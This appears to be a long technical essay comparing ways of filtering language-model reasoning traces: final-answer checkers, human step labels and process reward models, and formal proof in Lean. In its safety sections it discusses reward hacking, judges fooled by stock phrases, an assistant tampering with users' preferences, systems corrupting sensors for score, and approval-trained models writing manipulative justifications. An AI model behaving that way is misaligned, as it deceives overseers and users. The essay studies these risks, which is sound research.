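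- **Rejection sampling.** DeepSeek sampled several traces per prompt from the new model and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Roughly 395,000 were in mathematics and 211,000 in code. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
- **More reinforcement learning.** This stage combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

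During rejection sampling, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge responses to some questions that rules could not grade, by giving it the reference answer and the model's response. Under the example prompt in *DeepSeek-R1*, a response is marked incorrect if it has major errors in key reasoning steps. DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. The best-known example of final-answer training therefore included some filtering of the reasoning, although R1-Zero's training did not.

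R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME, so the extra stages added little to R1-Zero's result there. But the 800,000 samples were very useful for training other models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6% after fine-tuning on them, while a Qwen base model of the same size reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs), and it gives three reasons for dropping them. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, PRMs are open to reward hacking and take extra resources to retrain, which DeepSeek also holds against ORMs. DeepSeek grants that PRMs are good at ranking finished responses and can help guide a search, but it found these benefits too small to justify the extra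 computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek publishes no measurements from its PRM attempts and says that their failure does not prove the approach unworkable. It reports a related problem with its preference-based rewards, which it used for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Inside the checker

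The argument so far assumes that the check works, but even extracting the answer from the response can go wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

The right way to compare an answer with the reference depends on the task. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a fairly typical mix of methods. It uses exact string matching for one set of reading questions, and a program called Math-Verify to test whether two mathematical expressions are equal. For trivia and medical questions, a small language model receives the question, the reference and the answer, and outputs YES or NO. It does not receive the reasoning, so it still checks only the final answer. For code, each solution is run on test cases.

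Good test cases take work to produce. The competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish theirs, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded tests that gave wrong results on known-correct submissions and selected tests that exposed known-incorrect ones.

### How often checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. Language-model judges tend to accept too much, though not all learned checkers do. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements from many studies, including these:

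| Checker | Test material | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Correct answers and artificially corrupted ones | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The two MATH-500 rows are the fairest comparison because they come from the same study, by Cai and colleagues. The effect of these error rates on a training set depends on how often the generator is right. If half of its traces have correct answers, about 29% of the answers kept by the language-model judge would be wrong. On problems that the generator solves only 5% of the time, about 88% would be wrong, provided the error rates stayed the same. In both cases, the rule-based checker would lose a tenth of the traces with correct answers and keep no wrong answers. For rejection sampling on hard problems, accepting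 wrong answers is therefore much worse than rejecting correct ones.

In reinforcement learning, what counts is the gap between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at rate ρ⁻. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the gap is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is 1 for a perfect checker, about 0.90 for the rule-based checker above, and 0.50 for the language-model judge. J treats errors as random, but real errors follow patterns. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejections to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer. In its audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. That is a share of the rejections, so it is not comparable with the 10.4% in the table. False rejections also tend to affect several traces for the same question, so sampling more traces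 may not help if the checker cannot read the answer.

Rule-based checkers miss more correct answers outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that, on average, these checkers recognised 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science.

Xin measures false rejections without a human referee by rewriting a reference answer in ways that cannot change its meaning and testing whether the checker still accepts it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that used such rewrites, in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on formats it was meant to handle. The audit also found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more, presumably because it allows a small relative error.

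Some language-model judges accept a response that consists of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Both models are old, and newer judges may do better, but the rule-based checkers have no comparable weakness. DeepSeek still considers a language-model judge with a reference answer fairly safe from reward hacking when the answers are short and well defined.

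Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because they cannot cover every input. Measured pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 19% to 29% when researchers used about 80 times as many tests. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these samples were wrong, so the larger set also rejected some correct programs.

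Nearly all of these rates come from fixed collections of responses. During training the responses change, and a checker's error rate may change with them.

### Repairs

Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers, so an obvious fix is to check rejected answers again. *TinyV* does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that runs only when the rules reject an answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The small model might also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected, but *TinyV* does not report how often. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points from a similar combination, with 25.7% more training time.

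Cai and colleagues keep the checker unchanged and correct the training signal. They send about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small model, use its judgments to estimate how often the checker's rules reject a correct answer, and adjust the training updates to compensate. This improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. For code, fixing the worst tests can be enough. In one audit, repairing the 18 worst test suites eliminated about half of the cases in which incorrect code passed.

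A much more accurate checker may improve the trained model only slightly. xVerify, a model-based checker, is far more accurate than Math-Verify at grading answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. False rejections seem to lower scores after mathematics training by a few points at most. That evidence is narrow, though, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model.

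### Limits that supporters accept

A final-answer filter works only on problems with a known answer that a program can recognise. DeepSeek says it could not build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing. For such tasks, it used human-written training data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues make the same point about open-ended questions and complex tasks for AI agents, where several outcomes may be acceptable. With the filter, people no longer have to read the traces, but someone still has to supply an answer or a set of tests for every problem.

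Even with an answer key, checking the final answer provides very little information about a trace. The mathematics samples in DeepSeek's fine-tuning set average about 6,100 tokens, and a pass or fail provides at most one bit about the whole sample. If the model passes only 5% of the time, the average falls to 0.29 bits, because the result is usually a failure and therefore easy to predict. GRPO then applies the same weight to every token in the trace, so, as in ORM training, only averaging over many traces can separate sound lines from bad ones.

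A trace can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, especially on tasks where guessing often works. On CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues found accepted traces that said the chosen answer fit the question without explaining why. They warned that yes-or-no questions would produce many poor traces, and called filtering out bad reasoning in such settings an open problem.

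## The case for human checks of every step

A person who reads a trace line by line can reject one that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, which a final-answer check cannot do. The reader can also mark where a trace first goes wrong. On hard problems most traces contain a mistake somewhere, so, as Lightman and colleagues point out, rejecting one more whole trace gives a reward model little information. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, marking its position provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a pass or fail label.

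Step labels also favour reasoning that people can follow, since labellers cannot justify approving a step they don't understand. Uesato and colleagues think this matters most when people need to use the reasoning itself. A right answer with a muddled explanation may confuse a pupil more than it helps, and someone who asks a factual question may need to see the sources before relying on the answer.

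Step labels also don't require an answer key. Lightman and colleagues expect that more complex fields will often lack answers that a program can check. In those fields, a person judging a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway, so marking that mistake takes little more work than giving a verdict on the whole solution.

Supporters also want to avoid rewarding a model for reaching a good result by means nobody approved. They are concerned about more capable systems that act in the world, since the worst case in school arithmetic is a lucky guess.

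### The safety argument

The best-known statement of this concern comes from Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from the research organisation Ought. In the terms of Stuhlmüller and Byun, developers optimise an outcome-based system end to end on its final results. They build a process-based system out of subtasks that people understand, and supervise the reasoning steps directly. The argument for the process-based kind runs roughly as follows:

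1. People cannot fully specify a long-term goal such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them". Outcome-based training therefore relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in that does not fully separate what is good from what looks good.
2. Training pushes a system towards whatever scores well on the proxy, and more capable systems find more ways to score well.
3. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is an easier way to raise the score, some system will eventually do it.
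4. Suppose instead that people understand the role of every component and have reasons, other than its measured results, to expect it to fill that role. They then have no need to optimise the system against an outcome measure.
5. A system built this way may avoid the failure in step 3.

Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction". DeepSeek's trouble with reward hacking is a small example of the first two premises. The third is a prediction about much stronger systems. The argument depends most on the fourth, which a step filter for traces satisfies only in part. They have in mind a system of separate parts, such as a literature review in which one part finds studies and another checks whether each was a randomised trial. In a chain of thought, a single network writes every step, and the labeller approves the text without seeing the computation behind it. Stuhlmüller and Byun also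 note that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts each layer to make the whole network work.

The essay's second argument concerns tasks with no outcome to check, such as a thirty-year forecast that nobody can wait thirty years to grade. People trust some plans without having seen similar ones succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment plan and its modules were well understood. Applying this to AI requires breaking a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, which Stuhlmüller and Byun describe as the fundamental problem for their approach.

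Uesato and colleagues give a more specific argument about tampering, in which a system corrupts its own feedback to get a better score. An assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, an action that shifts their future preferences gets no extra reward for the shift. The assistant could still take such an action, but training would no longer favour it. Developers could keep outcome-based training and penalise tampering whenever they notice it, but they would miss cases that are hard to detect.

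The protection depends on people judging each step on its own merits. Uesato and colleagues note that raters may instead defer to the final outcome, which would then influence the feedback again. They say the tampering argument still needs empirical support, which their own experiments could not provide because grade-school maths problems give a model nothing to tamper with.

### A negative alignment tax

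Safer methods can reduce a system's performance, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. A developer under competitive pressure may reject a safer method for this reason. Lightman and colleagues claim that step supervision has a negative alignment tax, because their PRM selected correct answers more often than their ORM. Developers would then have a reason to adopt the safer method even if they cared only about performance. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualifies the claim with "at least in the math domain".

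The experiments support a narrower claim than OpenAI's announcement makes. Lightman and colleagues kept their generator fixed and used the PRM only to choose among its finished traces, whereas the announcement says process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse. They showed that using step labels to select traces need not reduce performance, but training a generator on step rewards still could.

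Stuhlmüller and Byun were less optimistic about performance. They wrote that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single metric, and that computer vision and language processing had moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones. They expected strong pressure for other fields to do the same, but less if process-based systems became good enough.

### Steps that people cannot follow

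Labellers can approve only what they understand, so step supervision may keep a model from surpassing them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of computer chip layout, where a program can optimise measured power consumption and area, but feedback on each design decision would require detailed expert knowledge. They conclude that process-based methods will need better human understanding to stay competitive, perhaps with help from AI tools.

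Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, makes the point much more strongly. He responds to a version of process-based supervision described by the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI proposes one action at a time and people judge each proposal before seeing its consequences. One of Byrnes's examples is move 37, a strong move by the Go program AlphaGo that made little sense to human experts. A system that needs approval for every step would lose moves like that one.

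In his other example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the tempering temperature of its steel. This might be an excellent idea, but an auditor could not tell without knowing a lot about the design so far. The auditor has to distinguish the question from a thousand similar ones that would achieve nothing, which takes more than seeing that it is sensible. A careful enough audit would mean redoing much of the project.

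Byrnes also expects training for approval to affect how an AI explains its proposals. The AI may learn to write increasingly elaborate justifications, which could turn into subtle manipulation, or into false statements where auditors cannot check. He still thinks the method would remove the incentive to seize power in the real world, because training would never reward doing so. His main objection is the alignment tax, which he expects to be very high for advanced systems. He allows that it may be zero or negative for current ones, so the results of Lightman and colleagues do not contradict him.

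A supporter can answer that the method is meant to reject steps nobody understands, and Byrnes concedes that people may want this. The objection also seems weaker for mathematics than for projects. A mathematical trace is supposed to contain its own justification, and a writer can usually expand an obscure step into several simple ones, though this makes the trace longer and requires more labelling.

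### How OpenAI made PRM800K

For PRM800K, people labelled individual steps in solutions to about 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. The solutions came from a generator that Lightman and colleagues had fine-tuned from GPT-4. In the first phase of collection, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. In the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative.

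Stopping at the first mistake saves labour and spares labellers from deciding whether a later step is right when it follows correctly from a mistaken one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats that question as ill-defined and labels prefixes instead. A prefix is the trace up to a given step, and it counts as wrong if it contains an error. For *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had labellers judge every step and count any step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong.

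Lightman and colleagues selected traces for labelling instead of sampling them at random, because traces with obvious mistakes do little to improve a PRM. The second phase had ten rounds. In each round, the generator produced multiple solutions per problem, and the current best PRM scored them. Labellers then received the highest-scoring solutions among those with a wrong final answer. Each of these solutions had to contain a mistake that the PRM had missed, unless the answer checker had misgraded the solution. The researchers retrained the PRM on all the labels so far before the next round.

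This selection explains the dataset's odd composition. Only 13.2% of the second-phase traces reach a correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first phase. Yet 74.1% of the second-phase step labels mark correct steps, because a wrong trace contributes several good steps and then at most one bad one. Neither figure measures how often the generator makes mistakes in ordinary use. To estimate the benefit of the selection, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller simulation in which a large PRM replaced the human labellers. Choosing convincing wrong-answer traces made the labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing traces at random.

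A step filter applied directly to PRM800K would keep at most about one trace in seven, since only 14.2% of its traces end correctly. But Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a PRM, which could then score any number of new traces, rather than to select training data for the generator. In human step supervision at this scale, people therefore check a sample of traces, and a model trained on their labels scores the rest.

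To qualify for the second phase, labellers had to agree with researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. The researchers had already marked the steps in these questions that one could reasonably call wrong. Each round also included 10 to 20 test problems at random points. The researchers used the results to remove labellers whose work had slipped and to write guidance on common mistakes. The raw collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the labels from training because those labels were for quality control or because the labeller could not complete the task.

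Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer but not a worked solution, to help them notice their own misunderstandings without steering them towards one method. The labels are therefore not independent of the final answer. Labellers may look harder for a mistake when they know that a trace ends wrongly than when they know that it ends correctly. Uesato and colleagues also showed their labellers a full reference solution.

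Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, acknowledge the same weakness in their own labels for physics traces, since knowing the answer could make subtle errors in right-answer traces easier to miss. When they tested this with models as judges, giving the models the correct answer helped them detect errors in wrong-answer traces, but there was no sign that it helped with right-answer traces. Human checkers may respond differently. The answer key may also be wrong. Of 99 physics questions they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

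### From step labels to a score

To train the PRM, Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict the label of each step after reading the problem and the trace up to that point. If ℓₖ is the human label on step sₖ, training minimises

loss = −Σₖ log p(ℓₖ | problem, s₁, …, sₖ)

where the sum runs over the labelled steps. Each label is a single token, so the ordinary machinery for training language models works without changes. The researchers found that they needed low learning rates, because classifying steps is a very different task from writing text. Once trained, the PRM can score every step of a finished trace in one pass.

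Labellers stopped at the first mistake, so the PRM trained only on steps whose predecessors had all passed. Its score pₖ can be read as the chance that step k is right if all the earlier steps are right, and the chain rule then justifies multiplying the scores to rate a whole trace. Uesato and colleagues instead labelled each step by whether everything up to and including it was correct. Their PRM's score after the last step therefore already covers the whole trace, and multiplying the scores would count doubt about an early step again at every later step.

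The main alternative to the product is the minimum, which is the score of the trace's weakest step. If a trace's three steps score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, its product is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.56 and its minimum is 0.60. A second trace scores 0.80 on all three steps, so its product is about 0.51 and its minimum is 0.80. Best-of-N would select the first trace if it ranked by product and the second if it ranked by minimum.

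The product also penalises length. If every step scores 0.98, a trace of 10 steps gets 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 and a trace of 100 steps gets 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, while the minimum is 0.98 for both. Some penalty is reasonable because a longer trace has more places to go wrong, but small errors in the scores compound. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the 100-step trace is sound about 90% of the time, yet a PRM that scores each step slightly too low, at 0.98, gives it 0.13. A writer could also lower the score by spreading the same reasoning over more lines.

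The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' tests. They tried the product and the minimum, each with neutral steps counted as positive and then as negative. Accuracy on their 500 test problems ranged from 77.4% to 78.2%, a gap of four problems. However, the traces they print mostly have ten or twenty steps. The length penalty would matter more for recent reasoning models, which write far longer traces.

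A PRM can also miss mistakes that look plausible. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. The trace gives 5 × 6 = 30 possible ways but includes only 5 that return the same colour, one per colour, for an answer of 1/6. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him, so 10 of the 30 ways return the same colour and the answer is 1/3. The PRM gave the faulty step a high score, and a labeller in a hurry could easily do the same.

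### How far labellers agree

If two competent people label the same trace differently, at least one of the labels is wrong or the question has no clear answer. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

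A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Uesato and colleagues accepted only 21 of 91 candidate labellers. Each of the 21 had found the first major mistake in at least three of four test traces. The researchers gave a fifth of the training problems to two labellers each. Four of the 21 labellers agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time, and dropping them removed 21% of the labelled data. The remaining labellers agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. This agreement is slightly overstated because the researchers used the same problems to decide whom to drop.

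These training traces came from problems on which the generator's most common answer was wrong. When a trace's final answer was correct, labellers judged whether the whole trace was sound. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 80%, the level expected if two people each approved 89% of traces at random. Uesato and colleagues suggest that errors can be subtler in traces with a correct answer than in those with a wrong answer, which often have one clear mistake.

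Human step labels are probably less reliable on right-answer traces. This is a problem for step filters, because those are the traces where human judgement is supposed to improve on a final-answer check. Disagreement between labellers also makes trace error rates uncertain. For one of Uesato and colleagues' best models, the average rate was 3.4%, but it was 0% if both labellers had to find an error and 6.8% if one was enough. Most of the labelling in PRM800K went into wrong-answer traces. Labels are probably more reliable there, but a final-answer filter would already have rejected those traces.

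Later studies measured agreement in other subjects. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators labelled 18 physics traces from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), three people looked for the first wrong step in each science or logic trace. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians reviewed 5,763 steps of medical reasoning. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports a test in which three people annotated ten legal traces.

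| Study | Subject | What labellers decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | School maths, hard for the generator | First wrong step | 92% (κ = 0.915) |
| Uesato and colleagues | School maths, right answers only | Whether the whole trace is sound | 87% (κ = 0.34) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics | Whether the final answer is right | 93% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics | Whether there is any error | 86% |
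| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics | Exact first wrong step | 43% |
| *LSR-Ben* | Science and logic | First wrong step | All three agree on 72% to 92% of traces |
| *MedPRMBench* | Medicine | Whether each step is wrong | 85% (κ = 0.69) |
| *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* | Law | Errors in the reasoning | κ = 0.82 |

The medical figure may be inflated because both physicians in a pair saw the same proposed labels, and a proposed label stood whenever a physician accepted it. The legal figure is high but comes from only ten traces.

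The physics results matter most for the argument about locating errors. A step filter depends only on whether a trace contains any error, and the annotators mostly agreed about that. Training a PRM also depends on where the error is, and they agreed on the position less than half the time, or 64% of the time if a difference of one step was allowed. In the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two models. When the physicists and the debate both identified a wrong step, it was the same step 51% of the time.

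One remedy is to have more people check each trace. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of 3,400 maths traces, three annotators out of at most five agreed on every label. This costs at least three times as much as a single label, and it leaves out traces on which no three of five annotators agree. Those may well be the traces for which a filter most needs human labels.

### What counts as a wrong step

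Some disagreement comes from unclear rules rather than careless reading. Lightman and colleagues define a neutral step in two ways. In the main text, it is an ambiguous step, which may be subtly misleading or a technically valid but poor suggestion. In the labelling instructions, it is a correct, reasonable and easily verified step that does not advance the solution. A subtly misleading step would be neutral under the first definition and probably negative under the second, so people who reuse the data have to choose between them. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) treats neutral steps as error-free but not optimal, which is close to the labelling instructions.

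The boundaries between steps are also unclear. Lightman and colleagues put each step on its own line, and Yeadon and colleagues number the steps. Both methods give labellers separate units to mark, but a line break is not always a break in the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues found that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error. Formatting can also affect the label. One labeller in Uesato and colleagues' study marked a trace as wrong because of a blank step before the final answer, though the researchers considered the trace correct.

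Retracted steps are even harder to judge. Suppose a solver tries one method, finds it leads nowhere, and switches to another that works. Under Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake, the first attempt could count as one because the solver has to undo it, even if every line of it is true. Yeadon and colleagues allow an abandoned attempt unless it includes a false claim. They adopted this rule after a pilot in which exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. Even so, in 8 of the 24 right-answer traces where they found an error, the error was in an exploratory branch or was explicitly repaired before the conclusion.

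Labelling in PRM800K ends at the first negative step, so a trace gets no credit for correcting a mistake later. This matters more for models like R1, whose successful traces often include a corrected mistake, than it did in 2023.

Long traces also contain failures other than false statements, such as repeating earlier work or abandoning a promising line of reasoning for no good reason. *ARBOR* (2026) describes a method for flagging steps like these. Four researchers in language processing reviewed the flags and confirmed 110 of the 176 they could decide on. They could not decide from the text in about an eighth of the cases involving an abandoned line of reasoning. More careful labelling would not help in those cases, because the trace lacks the information a judge needs.

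### Hours of expert reading

As models improve, fewer people can check their work and each check takes longer. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and had three leading models write step-by-step solutions. Annotators, most with an advanced graduate education in mathematics, labelled the steps using the official solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review. The final set of 1,860 steps in 200 solutions took more than 500 hours of human labour, or at least 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution.

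At that rate, 800,000 steps would take about 215,000 hours, roughly a century of full-time work for one person. PRM800K surely took much less time per step, because its problems were easier and it did not need three rounds of review for every label. But current models can solve most such problems, so new labels are most useful on material closer to the olympiad proofs. Even Pandit and colleagues made the task easier by leaving out solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps. A filter for training data would also have to handle such solutions.

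Yeadon and colleagues faced the same limit with a much smaller collection. Because resources were limited, physicists labelled only 174 of the 237 physics traces. The first judgements on the other 63 came from models.

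## The case for formal proof

Pandit and colleagues needed at least 16 minutes of expert labour to label each step of an olympiad proof. Programs that check formal proofs are much faster. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) reports that one checker for the proof assistant Lean takes roughly 100 seconds to check all of Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines of mathematics.

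Supporters of formal proof hope it can combine the strengths of both filters. A proof assistant checks every inference, as a step filter should, and needs no human judge. A proof it accepts has no wrong steps within its formal language, unless the checking software has a flaw. It can also grade proofs, a type of problem DeepSeek left out of R1-Zero's training. But most traces are in ordinary language, so another language model usually has to translate them first, and the guarantee does not cover the translation.

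### How Lean checks a proof

The ticket problem, with four tickets at $12 and a quarter off, takes two lines of Lean:

```
theorem tickets : 4 * 12 - 4 * 12 / 4 = 36 :=
  rfl
```

The first line states the claim and the second proves it. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel, a small program inside Lean that makes the final check on every proof, computes the left side: 4 × 12 = 48, a quarter of that is 12, and 48 − 12 = 36. Both sides are 36, so the kernel accepts the proof, but it would reject it if the first line ended in 38.

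Longer proofs chain many rules. One rule derives q from a proof of "p implies q" and a proof of p, and the kernel allows it only if p is the same statement in both. People rarely write proofs at this level of detail. They use programs that search for the small steps, or ask a language model. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean treats everything outside the kernel as untrusted, so it does not matter how a model came up with a proof. A filter must still reject proofs that add their own axioms or contain `sorry`, which marks a gap.

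Neither line mentions tickets. Whoever wrote the first line decided that 4 × 12 − 4 × 12 / 4 is what the four people pay, and the kernel cannot check whether that decision is correct.

### Proving the answer

One way to filter traces with a proof assistant is to translate the problem and a sampled answer into a formal statement and try to prove it. Zhou, Staats and colleagues did this in *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024), using the proof assistant Isabelle. Their system samples many ordinary traces for a problem. A language model turns the problem and each trace's answer into a formal statement, and the trace into an outline of a proof. Automatic provers then try to fill the gaps in the outline. The system takes a majority vote among the answers it proved, which beat ordinary majority voting by more than 12% on GSM8K.

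This method needs no answer key. It would reject ticket trace C, because nobody can prove that the price is 38, and it could rescue trace D if the translator reads "thirty-six" as 36. But it may also accept trace B, which subtracts 12 for a faulty reason, "because a ticket costs 12". Trace B's answer is right, so the formal statement is true, and a prover that fills gaps may supply the correct argument. A proof is therefore much stronger evidence that the answer is right than that the trace's reasoning is sound.

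### Proving single steps

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, translate each step separately. Their system works like this:

1. A generator writes five traces for a problem, using the trigger prompt "Let's think step by step", and a language model splits each trace into steps.
2. GPT-4o decides whether a step needs checking. If so, it writes a Lean statement that would support the step, with earlier results as assumptions. It gets up to three attempts to produce valid Lean.
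3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model that writes Lean proofs, tries up to 16 times to prove the statement.
4. The step gets one of four labels, depending on how far it came.
5. A very small neural network turns the sequence of labels into a score for the trace, and the system combines this with the score from an ordinary PRM.

In one example, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the trace replaces (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) with 4 × 6 × 1. This step becomes a Lean statement that the two products leave the same remainder when divided by 7, which the prover proves factor by factor.

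Liu and colleagues counted the labels for 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 wrote on MATH problems:

| Label | Share of steps | Share of these from traces with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translated and proved | 57% | 57% |
| Translated, not proved | 13% | 40% |
| No check needed | 23% | 44% |
| Not translated | 6% | 49% |

About 71% of the steps became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81% of those. Whether a step was proved is only weakly related to whether its trace reached the correct answer, partly because traces with wrong answers contain many correct steps. About 57% of the proved steps came from traces with a correct answer, compared with 51% of all steps.

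A missing proof is also poor evidence of a mistake, since the translation may be wrong or the prover too weak. Suppose a sound trace has ten steps and the system proves each independently with a probability of 81%. A filter that requires a proof of every step would keep the trace only about 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues avoid this by not rejecting anything outright. Their small network learns from final answers which sequences of labels tend to accompany correct ones, so it is closer to an ORM that uses formal evidence than to a proof of the trace.

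The gain in accuracy was modest. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 scored 49.1% with a single trace. Choosing among five traces gave 55.1% with the formal labels alone, 58.1% with the best existing PRM, and 60.0% with the full system. Combining an ordinary ORM with a PRM gave 59.6%, two fewer problems out of 500 than the full system. With GPT-4o as the generator, the full system scored 80.4% and the best PRM 79.8%. Checking the steps formally took four to eight times as many model queries as using a PRM. The translator and the prover are both old now, and a stronger prover would leave fewer true statements unproved.

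*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea outside mathematics. It translates steps into first-order logic, a simpler language than Lean's, and gives the formulas to Z3, a program that tests whether some statements imply or contradict others. A step passes if the statements already established imply it and fails if they contradict it. If they do neither, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense, and Z3 tests the step again.

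Suppose a trace about benefits includes the step that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from the birth year alone, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step passes. If the step gave "at most 15" instead, it would fail, and the solver should find it unsupported. Feng and colleagues write that it would contradict the premise, but the two are compatible, since anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18.

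The system passed far fewer traces than a final-answer filter would, but the traces that passed had correct answers more often:

| Test set | Traces that pass | Correct answers, all traces | Correct answers, passing traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

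In tax law, the filter kept only about a sixth of the traces with correct answers. It may have been right to reject some of the others, because the most common failure was a step without adequate support. The one-sixth figure is a pass rate, so it understates how many steps the system could translate.

Feng and colleagues also used the filter to choose training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,200 traces generated by Claude. Training on traces that passed the filter instead of randomly chosen ones raised accuracy from 78.5% to 79.7% on BioASQ and from 47.3% to 51.1% on ProofWriter. This filtering did not require the correct answers.

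### Writing the solution in Lean

A model can also write its whole solution as a formal proof, so that no one has to translate a trace afterwards. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in 2025, gets its first training data as follows:

1. A general model, DeepSeek-V3, plans a proof in ordinary language and writes it as a Lean outline, with `sorry` in place of the difficult parts.
2. A smaller prover model tries to fill each gap.
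3. If it fills them all, the system joins the pieces and Lean checks the complete proof.
4. The proof and DeepSeek-V3's plan together become a training example.

The model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when Lean accepts a proof. The resulting model solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection ranging from school competitions to undergraduate mathematics, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem. According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier DeepSeek prover had reached 60.2% with 16 × 6,400 samples. Lean checks only the formal half of each training example. DeepSeek-V3's plan is kept because the proof built on it worked, much as a final-answer filter keeps a trace because its answer matched.

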